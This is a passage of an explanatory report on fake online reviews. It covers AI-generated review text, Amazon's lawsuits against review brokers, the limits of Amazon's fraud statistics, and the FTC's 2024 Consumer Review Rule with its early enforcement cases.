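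AI has made the text of a review almost free. In July 2024 OpenAI charged $0.0006 for a thousand tokens of output from its model GPT-4o mini, enough for several hundred words. But the cost formula has no separate charge for writing, because the reviewer writes in return for the free product, and about 85% of the products in the Facebook sample came with no cash bonus. For the $25 product that costs $15 to make, a fake review still costs $19.37 if a machine writes it. AI could save the seller money on the minority of products that do come with a bonus. If it made the average bonus of $6.24 unnecessary, the break-even point would fall from 3.2 extra sales to 2.4.

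Easily generated text should matter more where reviewers don't have to buy anything. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) is a study of 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site where people review businesses. Because neither people nor models can reliably identify AI-written text, the researchers compared reviews linked to a confirmed transaction with unverified ones in the days just before and after OpenAI released new models or cut its prices. If businesses use AI to write fake reviews, the unverified reviews should change more.

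In the week after these events, unverified reviews became more negative relative to verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. The effect was modest and came mainly from new models, not price cuts, which makes sense if generating text was already so cheap that further cuts hardly mattered. New models also caused short bursts of reviewing. Lerman and colleagues think businesses were most likely attacking competitors, but they acknowledge that Trustpilot's filters may be better at removing fake praise than fake criticism. Unhappy customers who used the new models to write genuine complaints could also have contributed.

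The explanation, if it is right, fits the cost formula well. A verified attack on a $25 product on Amazon costs more than $27, while an unverified attack on Trustpilot requires no purchase. Amazon also accepts some reviews without a verified purchase, so cheap text could increase attacks there too, though these reviews may count for less in the star rating.

*AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, a study that uses Amazon data, argues that AI-generated summaries of a product's reviews lean toward the sentiments of the fake ones. If so, a seller who pays for well-written praise might influence even shoppers who read only the summary.

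More convincing fake reviews do not hide a product's links to other sellers who buy reviews. AI agents would be a bigger threat to network-based detection if they could run many accounts that each reviewed only a few products. Each account would still have to buy the product to get the verified purchase label.

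## Lawsuits against review brokers and the 2024 federal rule

Review brokers sell reviews or match sellers with paid reviewers, for example through Facebook groups. Some run large numbers of Amazon customer accounts, which they use to buy and review products for paying sellers. Amazon has sued brokers since 2015. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, brought its own case over paid Amazon reviews in 2019 and adopted a rule against fake reviews in 2024.

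### Amazon's suits from 2015 to 2026

Amazon filed its first suit in April 2015, against four websites it accused of publishing fraudulent reviews (Shandrow, 2015). In October it sued 1,114 unnamed people who offered reviews on Fiverr, a marketplace for odd jobs. The usual price was $5 (Roberts, *Amazon sues people who charge $5 for fake reviews*, 2015). Amazon did not sue Fiverr itself (E-Commerce Times, *Amazon Throws the Book at Fake Review Writers*).

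By 2022 Amazon was pursuing much larger operations. It sued AppSally and Rebatest, two brokers that together claimed almost a million members, according to ZonWizard's *Amazon New Crackdown on Fake Reviews*. In July it sued the administrators of more than 10,000 Facebook groups. Advertising Law Updates' *Amazon Sues Thousands of Sellers of Fake Reviews (Again)* describes the alleged exchange of refunds for reviews, which matches what He and colleagues had recorded. The American Genius reported that Amazon planned to use information from the case to remove fake reviews that its own systems had missed. Lawsuits can give Amazon information that it can't get from the text of a review. Amazon says it uses subpoenas to trace the sellers and payment services behind a broker.

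The brokers in the 2024 suits sold ways to change which reviews shoppers saw, as well as fake ratings. Amazon (2024) accused AMZ Mastery of selling fake "helpful" votes, which move a review further up the product page. Another broker sold "down votes", for which its workers clicked the "Report" button beside a client's negative reviews to get them taken down. Amazon presumably provides that button so that customers can help it remove abusive reviews. Sellers who bought down votes were therefore manipulating a safeguard as well as the rating it protects.

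Brokers often sell fake reviews for several platforms, and Amazon has begun to sue alongside other organizations they target. In July 2024 it sued the operator of ReviewServiceUSA.com together with the Better Business Bureau (BBB), a nonprofit that publishes business profiles and customer reviews. In October 2024 Amazon and Google filed parallel suits over Bigboostup.com. Amazon and the BBB filed a second joint suit in July 2025 over Skitsolutionbd.com, which sold fake reviews for both organizations' sites, according to Amazon's *Second joint lawsuit with Better Business Bureau targets fake review brokers*.

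In June 2026, in what appears to be the first BBB case, a judge in King County, Washington, permanently barred the defendant from selling reviews. The judge also awarded money and attorneys' fees and ordered the transfer of the defendant's domains, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the law firm that represents Amazon and the BBB. The case took almost two years, while campaigns in the Facebook groups often lasted less than a week. A court order can therefore prevent later fake reviews, but it comes far too late to protect shoppers who saw the earlier ones.

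### Two people and 75 websites

Amazon's largest seizure came in the summer of 2025, in a case against two people who operated more than 75 websites, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon to Seize 75 ‘Fake Review’ Websites After Court Victory*. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the operators advertised five-star reviews to Amazon sellers, then used fraudulent customer accounts to buy and review a client's product, so that each review appeared to follow an ordinary purchase. They also offered negative reviews of competitors' products. They tried to sell new seller accounts with fake documents to sellers whom Amazon had suspended, so a seller who lost an account for buying reviews could in principle have bought a replacement from them.

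The court ordered the transfer of all the domains to Amazon. A broker that loses a website also loses its search ranking and some repeat customers, but a new domain is cheap, and these two people had run dozens. Losing them all at once should hurt more than losing them one at a time. But sellers still gain as much from a fake review as they did before, so the demand remains.

In 2026 Amazon sued over a similar business, BuyAmzReviewsVotes.com. The lead defendant is based in Bangladesh, and Amazon alleges that the group used accounts it controlled to write five-star reviews timed to evade detection, according to ABA Journal's *Amazon sues review-selling websites, alleging fake online reviews*. The site is now inactive. beBOLD Digital's *Amazon Exposes Paid Review Pricing in New Lawsuit* lists the site's advertised prices: $30 for a verified review, $18 and up for a rating without text, and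 as little as $0.55 for a "helpful" vote.

These prices suggest what lawsuits might achieve by making brokers more expensive. If the $30 comes on top of the refunded purchase, a review of the $25 product that costs $15 to make pays for itself after 6.2 extra sales, up from 2.4 in a Facebook group that pays no bonus. For the product that costs $20 to make, the figure is 18.1, up from 8.1. Higher broker prices would therefore drive out sellers with thin margins first, and those whose goods are cheapest to make last. If the $30 already includes the purchase, the product that costs $15 to make needs only about 2.8 extra sales, and the broker is barely more expensive than the Facebook group.

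Two advertised prices for a fake review, $5 in 2015 and $30 in 2026, are very weak evidence about a whole market. The increase could mean that enforcement has raised brokers' costs, but inflation explains some of it, and the $5 reviews on Fiverr did not necessarily come with a verified purchase.

### What the number of blocked reviews leaves out

Amazon stopped more than 200 million suspected fake reviews in 2020, according to its *Creating a trustworthy reviews experience*. The company reported the same figure for 2022, then more than 250 million for 2023 and more than 275 million for 2024. For 2025, it reports only "hundreds of millions".

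The number of fake reviews Amazon blocks is a poor guide to the number it misses, which is what matters to shoppers. If the 275 million it blocked were 99% of all attempts, about 2.8 million got through. If they were 90%, about 31 million did. The increase from 2023 to 2024 is also ambiguous. Amazon may have become better at catching fakes, or brokers may have tried more often, in which case the number that got through probably rose too. The totals count suspected rather than proven fakes, so Amazon could also have lowered its threshold for suspicion and blocked more honest reviews.

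Amazon made a more relevant claim in 2023, that over 99% of the products viewed in its store have only authentic reviews. But Amazon cannot know this unless it can identify the fake reviews that its systems failed to stop. If most views go to popular products, the figure could be accurate even if fake reviews were common among the new, unknown brands that benefit most from them. A better test would start with products whose sellers are known to have bought reviews, as He and colleagues did, and measure how many reviews stay up and for how long.

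Amazon's legal totals are also hard to interpret because they cover different categories and so do not form a trend. Amazon reported action against more than 150 "bad actors" in 2023, then against 115 brokers over two years. It also said that more than 40 brokers and related websites stopped operating as a result of its legal actions in 2024. For 2025 it reported helping to shut more than 100 websites tied to fake reviews and scams, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Recasts Marketplace Fraud as a Broader Trust Problem*, but those websites may belong to only a few brokers.

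Brokers are still operating. Emily Osborne's *Five Stars Only*, published in October 2026 by the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, an advocacy group, found that they have kept up with improved detection by getting better at evading it. The report also says that Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up. The Bureau has made no finding against the company, and the economic models of Amazon's incentives do not settle the question either.

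Osborne proposes legal duties for both Amazon and the social media sites where brokers recruit, including ranking products with fake reviews lower in search results. She expects little from consumer education. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Akesson and colleagues, in which education reduced shoppers' losses. However, participants in an experiment probably pay more attention than the audience of a public awareness campaign.

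### The FTC's powers before the rule

In 2019, the FTC brought a case against Cure Encapsulations, which sold a weight-loss supplement on Amazon. According to the FTC's complaint, the owner told the operator of a review-selling website that the product needed an average of 4.3 stars to sell. The settlement included a $12.8 million judgment, which the FTC agreed to suspend if the company paid $50,000 and certain overdue taxes.

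At the time, the FTC could ask a federal court to order a company to give up money it had made by deceiving customers, but it could not seek civil penalties for a first offense of this kind. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the provision the agency had relied on did not allow courts to order companies to pay money. The FTC cited both problems when it announced the 2024 rule. With the rule in force, the agency can go straight to federal court and seek civil penalties (National Law Review, *Seeing Stars*, 2026), though these have little effect on a company that cannot pay them.

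### What the Consumer Review Rule bans

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), known as the Consumer Review Rule, took effect on October 21, 2024.

| Section | What the rule prohibits |
|---|---|
| 465.2 | Writing or selling reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's existence or experience, or buying them when the business knew or should have known they were false |
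| 465.3 | Nothing (reserved) |
| 465.4 | Offering an incentive on condition that a review is positive or negative |
| 465.5 | Certain reviews and testimonials by company insiders who do not clearly disclose their connection |
| 465.6 | Presenting a review site as independent when the business controls it |
| 465.7 | Using threats, intimidation or certain false accusations against negative reviews, or hiding such reviews while claiming to show all or most of them |
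| 465.8 | Buying or selling fake followers, views and similar signs of social media influence, if the buyer knew or should have known they were fake |

A typical refund-for-review deal on Facebook violates the rule in two ways. Section 465.4 prohibits making the refund conditional on a five-star review, and section 465.2 applies when a reviewer who never opened the box misrepresents their experience. Brokers are also liable, but according to FTC staff guidance, ordinary consumers who take the money are not.

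The "should have known" standard matters mainly when a seller hires an outside company and does not ask how it gets its reviews. Sellers have no general duty to check every review, but they may be liable if they ignore clear warning signs. FTC staff's examples include reviews that appear implausibly soon after purchase, an unusual number of reviews at once, and reviews of the wrong product. Some sellers and brokers already avoid the first two. The Facebook sellers asked reviewers to wait ten days, and BuyAmzReviewsVotes.com allegedly timed its reviews.

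Courts can impose civil penalties of up to $53,088 per knowing violation, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). If a court counted each review as a violation, twenty fake reviews could cost a seller more than $1 million. For the $25 product that costs $15 to make, a fake review costs $19.37, so a 1-in-2,700 chance of the maximum penalty would double its expected cost. The rule could therefore deter sellers even if the FTC caught very few of them. But it can only deter sellers whom the agency can find and collect from, which is harder when they are abroad.

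The missing section 465.3 would have banned review hijacking, in which a seller makes reviews of one product appear to be about a substantially different one. The FTC dropped the provision after commenters questioned what would count as a substantially different product. Kelley Drye's *FTC Finalizes Rule on “Fake Reviews”* notes that the final rule otherwise mostly followed the proposal. In 2023, the FTC had settled a case under older law with the supplement maker Bountiful, which paid $600,000 over merged product listings on Amazon. According to beBOLD Digital, Amazon tightened its own rules in May 2026 so that fewer products listed as variations of each other can share reviews.

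### What the rule leaves alone

The rule permits the kind of incentivized review that Amazon banned in 2016. A seller may give away products in return for reviews, and may expect those reviews to be positive, as long as the offer does not state or imply that the review must express a particular opinion. The rule therefore does not cover much of what went wrong before 2016, when sellers raised their ratings by choosing generous reviewers. The FTC could still challenge this practice, or a failure to disclose the free product, under its general ban on deception, but without the penalties that come with the rule.

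The rule also does not prohibit sellers from paying customers to delete truthful one-star reviews, although this too may be illegal under the general ban. Deleting a one-star review can raise a product's average more than buying a five-star review. For a product with 45 reviews averaging 4.1 stars, removing a one-star review raises the average by 0.07, while adding a five-star review raises it by 0.02.

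Under the rule, an AI-written review is fake if it purports to come from someone who does not exist. A customer may use AI to describe a real experience, because the rule targets the false claim rather than the software. In December 2025 the FTC withdrew its order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate reviews. DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025) describes this as a finding that Rytr was not responsible for fake reviews, despite its earlier settlement.

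The rule does not make a platform liable for reviews it merely hosts, which is its most important omission for Amazon. According to the FTC's staff guidance, this holds even if the platform asks customers for reviews and combines them into a star rating, and the platform has no duty to investigate whether the reviews are real. The rule also gives shoppers and honest sellers no right to sue. In Britain, by contrast, Amazon gave the Competition and Markets Authority formal undertakings in June 2025 to strengthen its detection of fake reviews and review hijacking and to punish the sellers and reviewers involved.

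### Enforcement so far

The FTC did little to enforce the rule in its first year. On December 22, 2025, it announced warning letters to ten companies it did not name. An FTC official said the letters signaled "readiness to enforce the rule", as Gennaro reported in *FTC Warns 10 Companies About Their Consumer Reviews* (2025).

The first known case came in April 2026, against the makers of TruHeight, a supplement that supposedly helped children grow taller. According to National Law Review, the FTC alleged that the company offered customers incentives for five-star reviews and had employees post fake ones. The company agreed to a proposed settlement. On May 11, the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly advertised local repair businesses that did not exist and posted five-star reviews for them. The complaint seeks civil penalties under the rule,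 according to LexBlog's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* (2026).

The FTC has also continued to bring review cases under its older powers. It accused Publishing.com of using testimonials from employees, relatives and people who had received cash or prizes, without disclosing those connections. According to Mondaq, the FTC brought these disclosure claims under the general ban on deception rather than the 2024 rule.

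Two FTC cases from the autumn of 2026 involved reviews along with other allegations. In October a court temporarily halted the business of Digital Forensics, which charged victims of sexual blackmail thousands of dollars for help that the FTC says it did not provide. The agency also accused the company of deceptive review practices, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme* (2026). In November the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle allegations that it suppressed negative reviews, broke its shipping promises and misled shoppers about its suppliers, according to Newsroom America's *SHEIN to Pay $100 Million to Settle FTC Allegations* (2026). The money is for consumer refunds and covers all the allegations together, so it can't be used to estimate what suppressing reviews alone would cost a company. Neither article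 mentions the Consumer Review Rule.

The accounts of these cases do not mention Amazon reviews. The FTC's best-known case about buying such reviews is still the one from 2019, and Amazon's own lawsuits remain the main legal threat to the brokers who sell them.
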